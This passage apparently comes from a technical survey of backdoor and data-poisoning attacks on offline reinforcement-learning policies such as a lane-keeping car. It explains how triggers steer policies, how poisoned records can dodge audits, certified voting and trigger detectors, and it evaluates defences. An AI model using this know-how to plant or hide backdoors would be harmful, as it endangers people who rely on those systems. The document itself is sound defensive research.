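These results weaken the objection that physical delivery is impractical, at least indoors, but they apply less well to roads. Zhang and colleagues' camera looks down on the workspace, so an object on the table keeps its place and size in the image, unlike a sign that a car is approaching. For the lane-keeping car, the evidence for physical delivery is still a traffic simulation and a few runs with miniature cars.

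### From the policy to the steering

The motors may not carry out the policy's output unchanged. Zhang and colleagues explain that industrial controllers may clip or reject a movement that exceeds their limits, or stop the arm. A cap on the car's steering angle would do something similar. But these limits wouldn't stop an arm from smoothly putting a battery in the wrong way round, or a car from steering gently into an exit lane, because neither movement exceeds them.

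This step still makes the attacker's work harder, because a controller is most likely to block the extreme actions that are easiest to plant. But it probably wouldn't stop every attack, such as the one that made the arms drop their items, because a gripper is allowed to let go of objects.

### How harm builds up

One wrong action often does little, because the policy corrects it at the next step. If the car holds its steering to one side for $n$ steps of length $\Delta t$, and this produces a constant sideways acceleration $a$, the car shifts sideways by

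$$d=\tfrac12\,a\,(n\,\Delta t)^2 .$$

If an override accelerates the car sideways at a firm 3 metres per second squared and each step lasts a tenth of a second, one overridden step moves the car 1.5 centimetres. Five consecutive steps move it 38 centimetres, ten move it 1.5 metres and twenty move it 6 metres, which is more than the width of a lane, because the distance grows with the square of the time. If the twenty steps are spaced five seconds apart, the policy can steer back after each one.

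Gong and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Twenty triggered steps in a row reduced return more than about twenty scattered ones in all 36 task-algorithm combinations. In the driving task, where a drive lasted about 200 steps, scattering the triggered steps cut the average loss of return by more than half, to 20.1%. On the running robot, ten triggered steps in a row reduced return by 31.3%, about three times the 10.5% reduction from five. On each of the three robots, twenty triggered steps in a row reduced return more on average than a trigger at every tenth step of a 1,000-step run, which is up to 100 steps.

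Later tests agree only in part. In *UBA-ORL*, Wang and colleagues compared the same two schedules of about twenty steps on two robots and three algorithms, and the sustained trigger did more damage in four of six cases. In one exception, a walking robot lost 14% of its return to the sustained trigger and 55% to the scattered one. Zhao and colleagues found that the sustained trigger did more damage in six of nine cases, and all three exceptions were on the running robot. In their tests, a trigger at every tenth step also usually did far more damage than a sustained one, the opposite of what Gong and colleagues found. A walking robot may not be able to recover from a single bad step, so the effect of duration probably depends on how much the task allows for mistakes. Tests of a policy with a suspected trigger should therefore use both schedules.

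The policy's memory determines how long one appearance of the trigger can affect its actions. A sequence model can respond until the trigger leaves its context window, the recent history it uses as input, whereas a policy that uses only the current observation stops responding once the trigger is out of view. With the 20-step window of Dai and colleagues and the car's ten steps a second, one brief appearance could influence the steering for at most two seconds, which is long enough for the 6-metre shift calculated above. A longer window would extend this period, and each new appearance restarts it, so a sign that stays in view or a car that keeps pace with the victim could prolong the override.

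The consequences can outlast the override window. If two seconds of steering take the car off at the wrong exit, the car will still be on the wrong road when the policy is driving normally again.

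## Auditing the dataset

Before training starts, the false records that would create an override are still separate entries in a file, so a developer can look for them there. But the term "dataset audit" also covers checks that don't look for such records. One confirms that a downloaded file is the one the publisher released. Another tests whether somebody else's policy learned from an owner's dataset. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that its data passed an audit even if nobody has looked for false records.

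### Checking that the file is the publisher's

A *hash* is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one steering angle in one drive changes the hash, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the original. If the publisher announces the hash, the developer can recalculate it after downloading the file and compare the two. This is little use if the hash is on the same page as the file, because whoever replaces the file can replace the hash too. A *signature* solves this problem because the publisher creates it from the hash with a secret key, and an attacker without that key can't sign an altered file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

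A *provenance record* describes the file's history, such as who recorded the drives and what software processed them. Google (2023) recommended combining signatures with SLSA, a framework for recording how developers built software. Such a record for the car's policy would name the dataset and the training code, and any missing information would be a reason to investigate.

Signing has advanced further for models than for datasets. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software that signs models of any format and size. The project belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which has since turned the project's signature format into a standard. In April 2025, Google (2025) still described signing datasets as a future goal. Three months later, the SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) presented an extension to datasets.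 *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which the Coalition for Secure AI's board approved that September, still has the phrase "building towards" tamper-proof records in its subtitle. OpenSSF presents signing on Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, as an example that other platforms could follow. A developer shouldn't assume that a robot or driving dataset has a signature.

The check also depends on knowing who should have signed. OpenSSF says its software supports self-signed certificates, which anyone can create in any name. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the user to state the identity they expect. If the developer mistakes a look-alike account for the original publisher and enters that account's name, the check will succeed.

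Used properly, signatures protect against a re-uploader who alters somebody else's weights, or an insider who swaps the file after the last test. They also reveal that a maintainer has changed a dataset since the developer examined it, though the maintainer can sign the new version. They don't stop a malicious publisher. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says that verification confirms the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators", but the creators may have intended a backdoor. Signatures also don't help if a contributor has deceived an honest publisher. If a research consortium accepts five false drives and signs the collection, the signature will still be valid.

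The relevant US guidance is the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, whose current edition dates from March 2025. NIST describes it as voluntary, and according to the OECD it pairs each kind of attack with mitigations and an assessment of their limits. It is therefore a guide to choosing defences, and a supplier's claim to follow it doesn't show that a particular dataset is clean. According to a summary by Venafi, a security company, an earlier edition recommended both cleaning the training data and attesting its provenance and integrity. That recommendation was for poisoning that makes a model worse on all inputs, but a defence against backdoors also needs both measures, because an authentic file can still contain false records.

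### Checking whether a policy learned from the data

*ORL-AUDITOR* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for dataset owners who suspect that somebody has used their data without permission. The auditor needs the dataset and a way to query the suspect policy, but not its weights. The method relies on the tendency of policies trained on the same data to choose actions of similar value in the situations that the data covers.

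The auditor first uses the dataset to train a critic $Q(o,a)$, which estimates the return from an action. They also train reference policies on it, usually 15, each from a different random start. To audit one trajectory, they show its recorded observations to every reference policy and to the suspect, and the critic scores the actions that each one chooses. This gives one series of scores per policy. The auditor averages the reference series and measures how far each policy's series lies from that average. If the suspect's distance is $d_s$, and the distances have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the test statistic is

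$$G=\frac{|d_s-\mu|}{\sigma}.$$

If $G$ exceeds a threshold, the suspect model is an outlier, and the auditor concludes that it didn't learn from this trajectory. Otherwise, the auditor concludes that it did.

Du and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks and four algorithms, with five datasets per task. For each dataset and algorithm, they audited 15 policies trained on that dataset and 120 trained on the other four. With one of their distance measures, the audit correctly identified between 95.1% and 99.5% of the policies that had used the data, and between 94.8% and 100% of those that hadn't. It also worked well on a running task with public datasets from Google and DeepMind.

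The abstract gives a false positive rate below 2.88%, but for one algorithm on a walking task the rate was 5.2% with that measure and 11.7% with Du and colleagues' default measure. A thief can also make the audit less reliable by splitting the data, training several policies and combining their outputs. Du and colleagues write that both success rates stay above 80% in that case, but in one of their results the audit recognised 52% of the policies.

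Du and colleagues describe the method as auditing individual trajectories, but their experiments don't quite establish that it can. Every policy in the negative group had trained on an entirely different dataset, rather than on the same dataset minus the trajectory in question. They did give competing methods a harder test of this kind, by splitting one dataset in half, and those methods did no better than guessing. They also explain the tool's resistance to combined policies by saying that the critic learns the general features of the data and doesn't memorise individual samples. If so, the tool may be unable to tell whether a policy trained on five particular drives out of 5,000.

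Neither result shows whether the policy was poisoned. If a few of the 5,000 drives teach the car to swerve at a marked sign, the reference policies may learn the same override, because they train on the same drives. A suspect policy that swerves would then look normal beside them, and the result would be positive, as it would be if all 5,000 drives were clean. A negative result means that the policy learned from other data, which could be clean or poisoned. If the attacker planted the override by altering the finished weights, the trigger may not appear in the dataset, and the audit would then never test the policy on it. *DIPBox* (2026), a later paper on tracking datasets, also treats the tool as a form of copyright protection.

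Even after somebody has found poison in a public dataset, such an audit could help identify policies that learned from it. Nobody seems to have tried this.

An owner can also put a watermark into a dataset before release, so that policies trained on the data learn it. *SoK* (2024), a survey of copyright auditing, says that the most widely adopted watermarks of this kind use a technique from backdoor attacks, and Du and colleagues note that an owner could watermark offline RL data this way. A valid signature would not reveal a watermark, so the car's developer should ask a supplier whether its data contains one.

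### Looking for false records

Four kinds of check could expose malicious records directly. No published study seems to have tested any of them on offline RL backdoors, so what follows is reasoning from how the attacks work. (Activation clustering and spectral signatures also look for suspicious records, but they need a trained model and belong with model inspection.)

A *range check* rejects values that can't occur, such as a steering value of 1.3 on a scale that ends at 1. It needs only the specification of the data and very little computation. But it misses poisoned records whose values are all valid, such as an image of a marked road sign paired with full left steering. A variant that looks for repeated values might do better against triggers that consist of fixed sensor readings. Real speeds rarely repeat to the last decimal place, so the same value in thousands of records would be suspicious,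 though an attacker could avoid this by varying the readings slightly.

*Re-computing the rewards* requires the rule that produced them and enough recorded information to apply it. For the car, a program would have to determine from the images and other sensor data whether the car was in its lane. In the earlier example with 20 false records, correcting their scores would remove the override. Zhao and colleagues' attack also relied on inflated rewards, so this check might have exposed it. The check would help much less with a sequence-model policy, because the reward made little difference when Dai and colleagues planted their override. The check is also hard to apply when the reward is a person's opinion of how well a drive went.

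The third check asks whether the *next observation follows from the recorded action*. With a model $\hat f$ of how the car moves, the developer calculates the error

$$e_t=\big\|o_{t+1}-\hat f(o_t,a_t)\big\|$$

at every step and examines the large ones. One step of the firm steering considered earlier moves the car sideways by only 1.5 centimetres and, at 20 metres per second, turns it by just under one degree. A camera could easily miss that, though a sensor that measures rotation might not. Over ten steps, the car should turn by almost nine degrees, so a file that shows it driving straight is clearly wrong.

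False alarms are the main difficulty, since potholes and wind also make a car move unexpectedly. The 5,000 drives contain five million steps, so a check that flags 1% of genuine steps produces about 50,000 false alarms. If the data also contains 1,000 falsified steps and the check flags all of them, only about 2% of the alarms will be real. Looking for several alarms in a row, or many at the same place, would narrow the search.

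The fourth check *compares contributors*. The developer trains a policy without one contributor's drives and measures how far that person's actions differ from the policy's. This works only if the developer knows reliably who recorded each drive and other people have driven in similar situations. The developer should look at the largest differences, because an average over all the contributor's steps would hide the attack. For example, suppose steering is measured on a scale where straight is 0 and full left is 1. If honest steps differ from the policy's choice by 0.05 and 20 false steps across five drives differ by 1, the contributor's average rises only from 0.050 to 0.054. On a public hub, one person may also open several accounts to make their own data look independently confirmed.

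The table shows the four checks applied to three invented records, each of which pairs the marked sign with a left turn. The exit lane is on the left.

| What happened, and what the file says | Range check | Re-computed reward | Next observation | Other contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car swerved out of its lane, but the file gives a full score | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if enough others passed the sign |
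| The car drove straight on, but the file says full left | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if enough others passed the sign |
| The driver really did take an exit lane, and the file says so | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | May flag it, but the driver may have had a good reason |

Recomputing rewards does not detect the second record because the car did stay in its lane, so the full score is correct and only the action is false. A developer with time for two checks should therefore recompute rewards and run the next-observation check.

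The third record is the hardest to detect because it contains nothing false. The attacker actually drove in a way that trains the policy to behave wrongly. An auditor can only become suspicious by comparing the attacker's drives with those of other drivers, which is impossible if the attacker supplied the only drives past that sign.

### Voting among separately trained policies

*Certified* training provably limits how much a given number of false records can affect the trained policy, without the developer having to find those records. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) was the first to do this for offline RL with guarantees that a developer can calculate.

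One defense is to divide the trajectories into separate partitions, for example 50, and train one policy on each. The policies then vote on every action. A trajectory's partition depends only on its own content, so adding a trajectory can't move any of the others. Each added trajectory can therefore affect only one policy and change at most one vote on each action.

Suppose that at some observation 40 policies vote to keep straight and 10 vote to steer left. Each policy that switches sides reduces the lead by two votes. After 14 switches the vote is 26 to 24, and after 15 it is 25 to 25. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the number of changes the vote can withstand is

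$$K=\Big\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\Big\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. A lead of 40 to 10 gives 15, or 14 if ties go to steering left.

The vote withstands about 15 corrupted trajectories if the attacker adds them to the dataset, but only seven if the attacker rewrites existing ones. Wu and colleagues count a rewritten trajectory as two changes, one removal and one addition, because the old version may have been in one partition and the new version may land in another.

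Removing a false trajectory would change at most one vote, so the car's developer can use the vote on the data at hand without knowing what the vote on a clean dataset would have been. If the vote is 40 to 10 and the attacker added no more than 14 trajectories, policies trained on clean data would have chosen the same action by at least 26 to 24. This holds for any observation, including one that contains the trigger, so the developer doesn't need to know what the trigger is.

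Voting helps even when the attacker supplied the only five drives past a certain sign, because those drives can influence at most five of the 50 policies. But it can also suppress legitimate behavior that is rare in the dataset. If only five drives show how to approach a level crossing, 45 policies trained without them can outvote the five trained on them.

The guarantee also requires each policy to be trained from scratch. If all 50 start from the same pretrained weights and those weights contain an override, all 50 may vote for the attacker's action, even if the fine-tuning data is divided among them. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on the guarantee if an attacker can change the training algorithm or a large number of trajectories. The guarantee means only that the false data didn't change the winning action, which can still be a bad one even if 40 policies trained on honest data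 agree on it.

The developer also needs enough data to divide, since splitting fifty drives among fifty policies would leave each with only one. In later tests on two Atari games, one set of voting policies scored lower than ordinary training did, earning 16.4 points compared with 20.1 in Freeway and 325.7 compared with 385.4 in Breakout. The voting policies withstood an average of 10.1 changes per step in Freeway and 6.6 in Breakout.

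Wu and colleagues also pooled votes over several recent steps, reasoning that good actions seldom change from one step to the next. This strengthened the guarantees in Freeway but often weakened them in Breakout and Highway, a driving simulation. The lane-keeping car might benefit on a straight road, but nobody has tested this.

### Why scattered steps void the guarantee

A guarantee that counts trajectories assumes that most of them are untouched. Suppose an attacker changes a share $p$ of single steps, chosen at random. The chance that a trajectory of $T$ steps contains at least one of them is

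$$1-(1-p)^T .$$

If 10% of steps are falsified at random, a trajectory of ten steps has a 65% chance of containing at least one false step, and a trajectory of 50 steps has a 99.5% chance. The chance that a given 1,000-step drive by the car contains none is about $10^{-46}$, so all 5,000 drives would contain false steps. The guarantee in the example covers seven rewritten drives. The attack of Gong and colleagues changed 10% of single-step records at random, so it falls far outside a guarantee of this size.

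Even if the attacker packed that 10% into whole trajectories, it would fill 500 drives, which is still far too many. Scattering matters more at low rates. If one step in 1,000 is false, the car's dataset contains 5,000 false steps. They would fill five drives if packed together, too few to overturn a vote of 40 to 10. But scattering them at random would put at least one in about 63% of the drives, or more than 3,100.

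The attack can still fail when the guarantee is void. With one false step per 1,000, most of the 50 policies might still learn to keep straight at the marked sign, but there is no longer a proof that they will.

Whether an attacker can scatter false steps across many drives depends on their access. A contributor can falsify only their own drives, so a guarantee based on the number of falsified trajectories suits this threat well. A dataset maintainer, or a tampered component that loads the data, can change a few steps in every drive. Against these threats, the developer needs a guarantee based on the number of falsified steps.

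### Limiting the influence of every record

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, offer guarantees of both kinds. (Liu and Cullen also led the later work on malicious practice partners.) They use *differential privacy*, a technique for training on sensitive data without revealing much about any one person. The algorithm adds random noise while it trains, so that no single record can influence the result very much. For two datasets $D$ and $\tilde D$ that differ in a limited number of records, training $\mathcal M$ satisfies

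$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(\tilde D)\in S]+\eta$$

for every set $S$ of possible policies. Here $\eta$ is a small probability, and $\epsilon$ grows with the number of records that differ. The developer trains 50 policies in this way with different noise. For actions from a list, the 50 policies vote, and the developer calculates how many changed records the winner could withstand. Ignoring sampling error and $\eta$, a vote of 40 to 10 holds as long as $0.8\,e^{-\epsilon}>0.2\,e^{\epsilon}$, which requires $\epsilon$ to be below 0.69.

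Another guarantee concerns the average return. If the clean policy's expected return is $J(\pi)$ and the highest possible return is $b$, the poisoned policy's return satisfies

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge e^{-\epsilon}\big(J(\pi)-b\,\eta\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.69$ and a negligible $\eta$, a car that would have averaged 950 points still averages at least 475. This bound gives little protection against an action override, which may barely lower the average return. In principle the inequality also applies to roads where the trigger appears, but the developer would have to know how well a clean policy performs on those roads.

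The paper's main result is of this second type. Its abstract says that performance drops by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for earlier work. The 7% is a share of trajectories in Freeway, about 70 out of 976. Liu and colleagues say the same guarantee holds for about ten times as many poisoned single steps, which would be roughly 700 out of two million, or 0.035%.

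The figure for COPA, the earlier work, looks doubtful because 0.008% of 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory. It may come from a much larger dataset, or it may be a fraction printed as a percentage. If it is a fraction, COPA would tolerate 0.8%, and the improvement would be about ninefold, not nine-hundredfold.

The guarantees for single actions are more relevant to an override, and the gain over COPA's voting on separate partitions depends on the game. When Liu and colleagues set the noise so that DQN, a value-based algorithm, earned about as much as COPA did, its actions in Freeway withstood an average of 58.7 changed trajectories, compared with 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout, the averages were 7.6 for DQN and 6.6 for COPA. More noise gives stronger guarantees but worse policies. With C51, another value-based algorithm, the highest noise level in Breakout raised the average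 to 21.7 trajectories but cut the return from 389 points to 103.

For single steps, the highest average in any of these tests was 160 out of two million. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 5% of their data, which in a dataset that size would be 100,000 steps, more than 600 times as many. No published guarantee for single actions seems to come close to covering the large poisoning attacks that researchers have measured in offline RL. The guarantees are useful against a contributor who supplies a handful of trajectories, if the developer has good reason to believe the number is that small.

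COPA also can't be applied directly to the lane-keeping car, because it requires a policy that chooses from a list of actions, and the car's steering is a continuous number. Liu and colleagues tested their method on one task with continuous actions, a running robot, but reported only guarantees for its average return. The car's developer could let the policy choose among fixed steering angles. If the angles are closely spaced, however, 40 policies that agree on a gentle left turn might split 20 to 20 between two neighbouring angles, and the tied vote would provide no guarantee even though both angles were safe.

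## Inspecting the finished model

Certified training helps only developers who train a policy themselves. If the developer of the lane-keeping car downloads a finished policy, they may have no dataset to audit, but they can examine the policy. They can search for an input pattern that acts like a trigger, look for inputs that the network processes in an unusual way, or compare the policy with others whose history they know. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. A steering policy has no such list, which causes problems for several of them.

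### Reconstructing a possible trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, starts from the outputs and works backwards. Suppose for now that the car chooses from a list of actions. The developer takes one action $a$ and searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the policy choose $a$ whatever else the camera shows:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{o}\ell\big(a,\ \pi((1-m)\circ o+m\circ\Delta)\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1 .$$

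The mask $m$ marks which parts of the observation $o$ to overwrite, $\Delta$ holds the new values, and $\circ$ multiplies component by component. The loss $\ell$ is small when the policy chooses $a$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search penalizes large masks.

The developer repeats the search for every action and compares the sizes of the masks. A large enough change will push almost any policy towards any action, but the attacker's action should need a much smaller one because the backdoor provides a shortcut to it. Suppose four actions need masks of 310, 280, 330 and 295 pixels, while full left needs only 12. The median of the five sizes is 295, and the median distance from it is 15. Neural Cleanse divides each action's distance from the median by 1.48 times the median distance, and treats an unusually small mask as suspicious if the result is above 2. Full left scores about 12.7,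 and no other action scores above 1.6.

The search requires the weights and some clean observations, but no examples of the trigger. It assumes that the trigger is small and leads to the same action everywhere.

It also requires a list of actions, which the real car doesn't have. If steering and pedal each range from −1 to 1, and an output within 0.05 of the target counts as a match, each range splits into 20 bands and the developer has to run 400 searches. The simulated walking robot, whose actions have six components, would require 64 million. Searching only for extreme actions would reduce this to four searches for the car and 64 for the robot. This shortcut has some appeal because extreme actions were the easiest to implant in Dai and colleagues' tests. But nobody seems to have tried it, and it would miss a trigger that causes a gentle turn into an exit lane.

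Gong and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to 36 poisoned policies, one for each combination of their four tasks and nine algorithms. It detected one walking policy and one driving policy, but none of the hopping or running policies. The researchers point out that their policy-level backdoor has no single target action for the search to find. The result may slightly overstate the failure, because some of the policies had barely learned their task. Since all 36 were poisoned, the test didn't measure how often Neural Cleanse would flag a clean policy.

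Neural Cleanse can also fail when a policy chooses from a fixed list of actions. Yu and colleagues adapted it to Atari policies that they had compromised with TrojDRL. In Breakout, the original policy averaged 445 points. With the trigger present, the score was 33 without a defence and 23 with Neural Cleanse. The defence didn't help in Pong either, and in Space Invaders it recovered slightly under half of the loss. Yu and colleagues blame the poor results on inaccurate reconstruction of the triggers.

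Two newer methods designed for RL policies, BIRD and SHINE, reconstruct triggers and then retrain the policy to ignore them. Reconstruction took 12 minutes with BIRD and 4.8 hours with SHINE in the same Atari tests, so a car company could easily run either. Vyas and colleagues found that both methods restored policies damaged by TrojDRL in three Atari games, but neither restored policies damaged by an attack it wasn't designed for. If a trigger search finds nothing, that is therefore evidence only against the kinds of trigger the search can represent.

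### Looking for unusual groups in internal activations

A network's *activations* are the numbers that its internal layers compute for a given input. If a triggered image and an ordinary left-hand bend both make the car steer left, but for different reasons, the activations may differ.

Developers can use *activation clustering* to look for this difference. They feed the suspect records to the policy and save the activations of the second-to-last layer. They then compress each set of activations to a few numbers (three in the tests by Gong and colleagues) and use a standard clustering algorithm to sort the results into two groups. If one group holds less than a set share of the records (35% in these tests), they label the records in that group as triggered.

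The method needs records that contain the trigger, although the developer doesn't have to know which ones do. Someone who has downloaded only the weights has no such records unless the trigger appears in their own data. The method also assumes that triggered records are a minority and that the main division in the data is between triggered and clean records. It always sorts the records into two groups, so a clean dataset with many motorway drives and a few city drives could also cause a false alarm. For classifiers, the usual procedure avoids some false alarms by comparing only records with the same label, but continuous actions provide no labels.

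Gong and colleagues measured how well the method picked out individual poisoned records. *Precision* is the share of flagged records that are really poisoned, and *recall* is the share of poisoned records that the method flags. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .$$

The table gives the F1 scores of activation clustering, averaged over five repetitions. An F1 score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that finds nothing. AWAC and PLAS are two other actor-critic algorithms.

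| Algorithm | Hopping | Running | Walking | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| BCQ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| BEAR | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| CQL | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| IQL | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| PLAS | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| SAC | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| TD3+BC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

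Most of these scores are no better than guessing. The attack poisoned 10% of the records, so if the tested observations had the same mixture, flagging them at random would give a precision of about 10%. Activation clustering averaged 10.4% in hopping and 5.1% in running, and its precision was exactly 10.0% in four individual cases.

The driving results are very different. The method found every poisoned record for CQL with no false positives, did nearly as well for IQL and TD3+BC, and found no poisoned records for AWAC, BCQ and BEAR. Gong and colleagues suggest that the trigger made detection easier, because a white patch contrasts sharply with the pixels around it. The triggers in the robot tasks are unusual values in a few sensor readings, which may blend in better.

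Besides the patch, something about how each algorithm shapes its network must affect the scores. All nine driving policies trained on the same patch, yet their scores cover the full range from 0 to 1. CQL also scored 0.82 on the walking robot, which has no camera.

A visible patch could also produce a high score even if the policy has barely learned the backdoor. In the driving task, IQL lost very little return when the trigger appeared, so it may hardly have learned the backdoor, but its activations separated the triggered images almost perfectly. The clustering may have detected the patch itself rather than a hidden response to it. Repeating the test on a policy trained with clean data would help distinguish the two. If the triggered images also form a separate group in that policy, the method is detecting unusual images, which is still useful for cleaning a dataset but is little evidence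 of whether a policy is compromised.

*Spectral signatures* use the same activations but give each record a score instead of sorting the records into groups. If $h_i$ is the list of activations for record $i$, $\bar h$ is the average over all records, and $v$ is the direction in which the activations vary most, the score is

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The developer removes the records with the highest scores. This works if the trigger causes more of the variation than ordinary differences between roads do. The developer also has to decide how many records to remove. Gong and colleagues set the limit at 1.2 times the true number of poisoned records, which a real developer would not know.

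Even with that help, spectral signatures did badly. They caught 10.6% of the poisoned records in hopping, 7.1% in running and 30.5% in walking, while removing 12% of all records at random would catch about 12% of the poisoned ones. Their best F1 on the three robots was 0.68, for IQL on the walking robot. For the driving task, Gong and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.34 across both methods. Activation clustering alone averaged 0.42, which implies about 0.26 for spectral signatures.

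### The same methods on a sequence-model policy

Dai and colleagues tried both methods on Decision Transformers that contained an action override. Activation clustering had a precision and a recall of zero.

Their version of the spectral method learns what activations look like on normal data and flags any input whose activations deviate from that pattern by more than a threshold. On the running robot, thresholds of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 caught every triggered input, with false alarm rates of 37%, 15% and 3%. At 2.5, it caught none. On the hopping robot, it caught no triggered inputs at any threshold but flagged 2% to 8% of clean ones. On the walking robot, it caught at most 1% of triggered inputs and flagged up to 32% of clean ones.

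The sudden drop in detection from 100% to 0% makes the good result hard to reproduce in practice. All the triggered inputs apparently deviated by nearly the same amount, between 2.0 and 2.5. A developer who had examples of the trigger could set the threshold just below that amount. A developer with only clean data might reasonably choose 2.5, because the false alarm rate there rounds to zero, and would then miss every triggered input.

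Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of activation clustering to the design of sequence models. A Decision Transformer processes observations, actions and returns-to-go together, and its activations differ far more between an observation and a return than between a clean observation and a triggered one. Clustering that splits activations along their largest difference will therefore separate them by input type and fail to isolate the trigger.

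This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It consists of two plots of activations, one from a clean model and one from a compromised model, both running on clean trajectories. The plots look almost the same, but activation clustering is meant to separate triggered from clean inputs within one model. A more direct test would cluster only the activations for observations, so that differences between kinds of input couldn't interfere. The explanation also doesn't account for the spectral method's success on the running robot, where the model has the same design.

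The experiment covered only one type of model, one random seed and one target action, in which every component was at its upper limit. A moderate action might leave a different trace in the activations and give different results. The zeros and the perfect detection on the running robot therefore may not hold for sequence-model policies in general.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose that the car's developer did have a detector as good as the best one on the running robot, which caught every triggered step and gave a false alarm on 3% of the others. If a share $r$ of all steps contain the trigger, and the detector flags a share $t$ of triggered steps and $f$ of clean ones, the chance that an alarm is real is

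$$P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\,t}{r\,t+(1-r)\,f} .$$

If one step in 1,000 is triggered, and the detector flags every triggered step and 3% of clean ones, the probability that a flagged step is triggered is $0.001/(0.001+0.999\times0.03)$, or about 3%. A drive of 1,000 steps would produce, on average, one real alarm and about 30 false ones, or a false alarm about every three seconds.

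One in 1,000 is a generous assumption, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden will show the trigger less often. If the trigger appeared in one step per million (a million steps is about 28 hours of driving), only one alarm in 30,000 would be real. Even at one in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to 0.1%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be real.

Counting alarms over a whole drive doesn't help much either. The compromised car would set off the detector on 3.1% of steps and a clean car on 3.0%, and a different road could easily change the rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. Looking for runs of alarms, as in a dataset audit, might help more, since a sign that stays in view for two seconds would cause 20 in a row. But false alarms can also come in runs because consecutive images are alike. An unusual tunnel, for example, could keep setting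 off the detector until the car leaves it.

### Comparing a policy with known examples

A developer can train a detector on many policies with known histories. They collect or train clean and backdoored policies, calculate the same statistics for each one, such as how widely the weights in each layer spread, and train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. Then they calculate those statistics for the suspect policy and run the classifier on them. This approach doesn't require the trigger or any triggered input, and if the statistics come from the weights alone, the developer doesn't have to run the policy. But it assumes that the suspect policy resembles the examples in architecture, task and training, and that any backdoor in it resembles the backdoors in those examples.

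The largest test of this idea is TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced in 2019. In a series of rounds, research teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes four RL environments.

In LavaWorld, a policy had to cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava. A poisoned policy headed for the lava when its observation contained values that the environment would never produce. In Randomized LavaWorld, the lava squares were placed randomly, and the trigger was a cross of five of them, a pattern that rarely occurred naturally. In Colorful Memory, the policy had to remember an object it had seen earlier. The trigger was a pattern of wall colours that was out of sight by the time the policy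 reached the goal, so a poisoned policy had to remember the trigger as well.

The fourth environment, a version of Safety Gymnasium, is the closest to the lane-keeping car. A wheeled robot drove to a target and avoided an obstacle while other objects wandered around the robot. If those objects flanked or followed the robot in a certain way, a poisoned policy drove at the obstacle. This trigger resembles the traffic triggers that Chen and colleagues tested in offline RL. In all four environments, the policies learned online. The backdoor was policy-level in each case because it reversed the policy's goal instead of forcing one action.

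The LavaWorld round in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* dates from July 2023, and NIST's records date the Safety Gymnasium round to October 2024. For the randomized version, NIST poisoned a known percentage of a set of policies with a known trigger and gave the set to the teams. A car company has no comparable set. To build one, it would have to train dozens of lane-keeping policies with the supplier's architecture and plant backdoors in half of them, without knowing what kind to plant.

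Reese and colleagues conclude from the programme as a whole that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models with reference sets, but is much less effective on large ones. They consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, though it takes far more computation. For offline RL, their most important finding is that methods transfer poorly between domains. A detector that worked on image models often failed on language models, and moving to a new domain took the teams significant work. A detector's success in another domain is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a Decision Transformer.

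Detectors can be fragile even within one domain. Reese and colleagues took a highly ranked detector for models that find objects in images, retrained it with 128 different values of a single setting, and ran every version on the same 119 models. About 10% of the 15,232 classifications were wrong, and the errors occurred across much of the setting's range, so there was no obvious value to avoid.

The choice of measure can also make a detector look better than it is. In one round, a team achieved the best score on the official error measure by reporting only two levels of confidence, 0 and 0.92. Another of its submissions separated poisoned models from clean ones better, with an AUC of 0.992, compared with 0.958 for the submission with the best official score. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

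The programme also found that models often develop "natural trojans", which are exploitable weaknesses learned from accidental patterns in untampered data, like the cracked windscreen described earlier. A positive inspection result therefore doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model.

### A detector that learns only from clean behaviour

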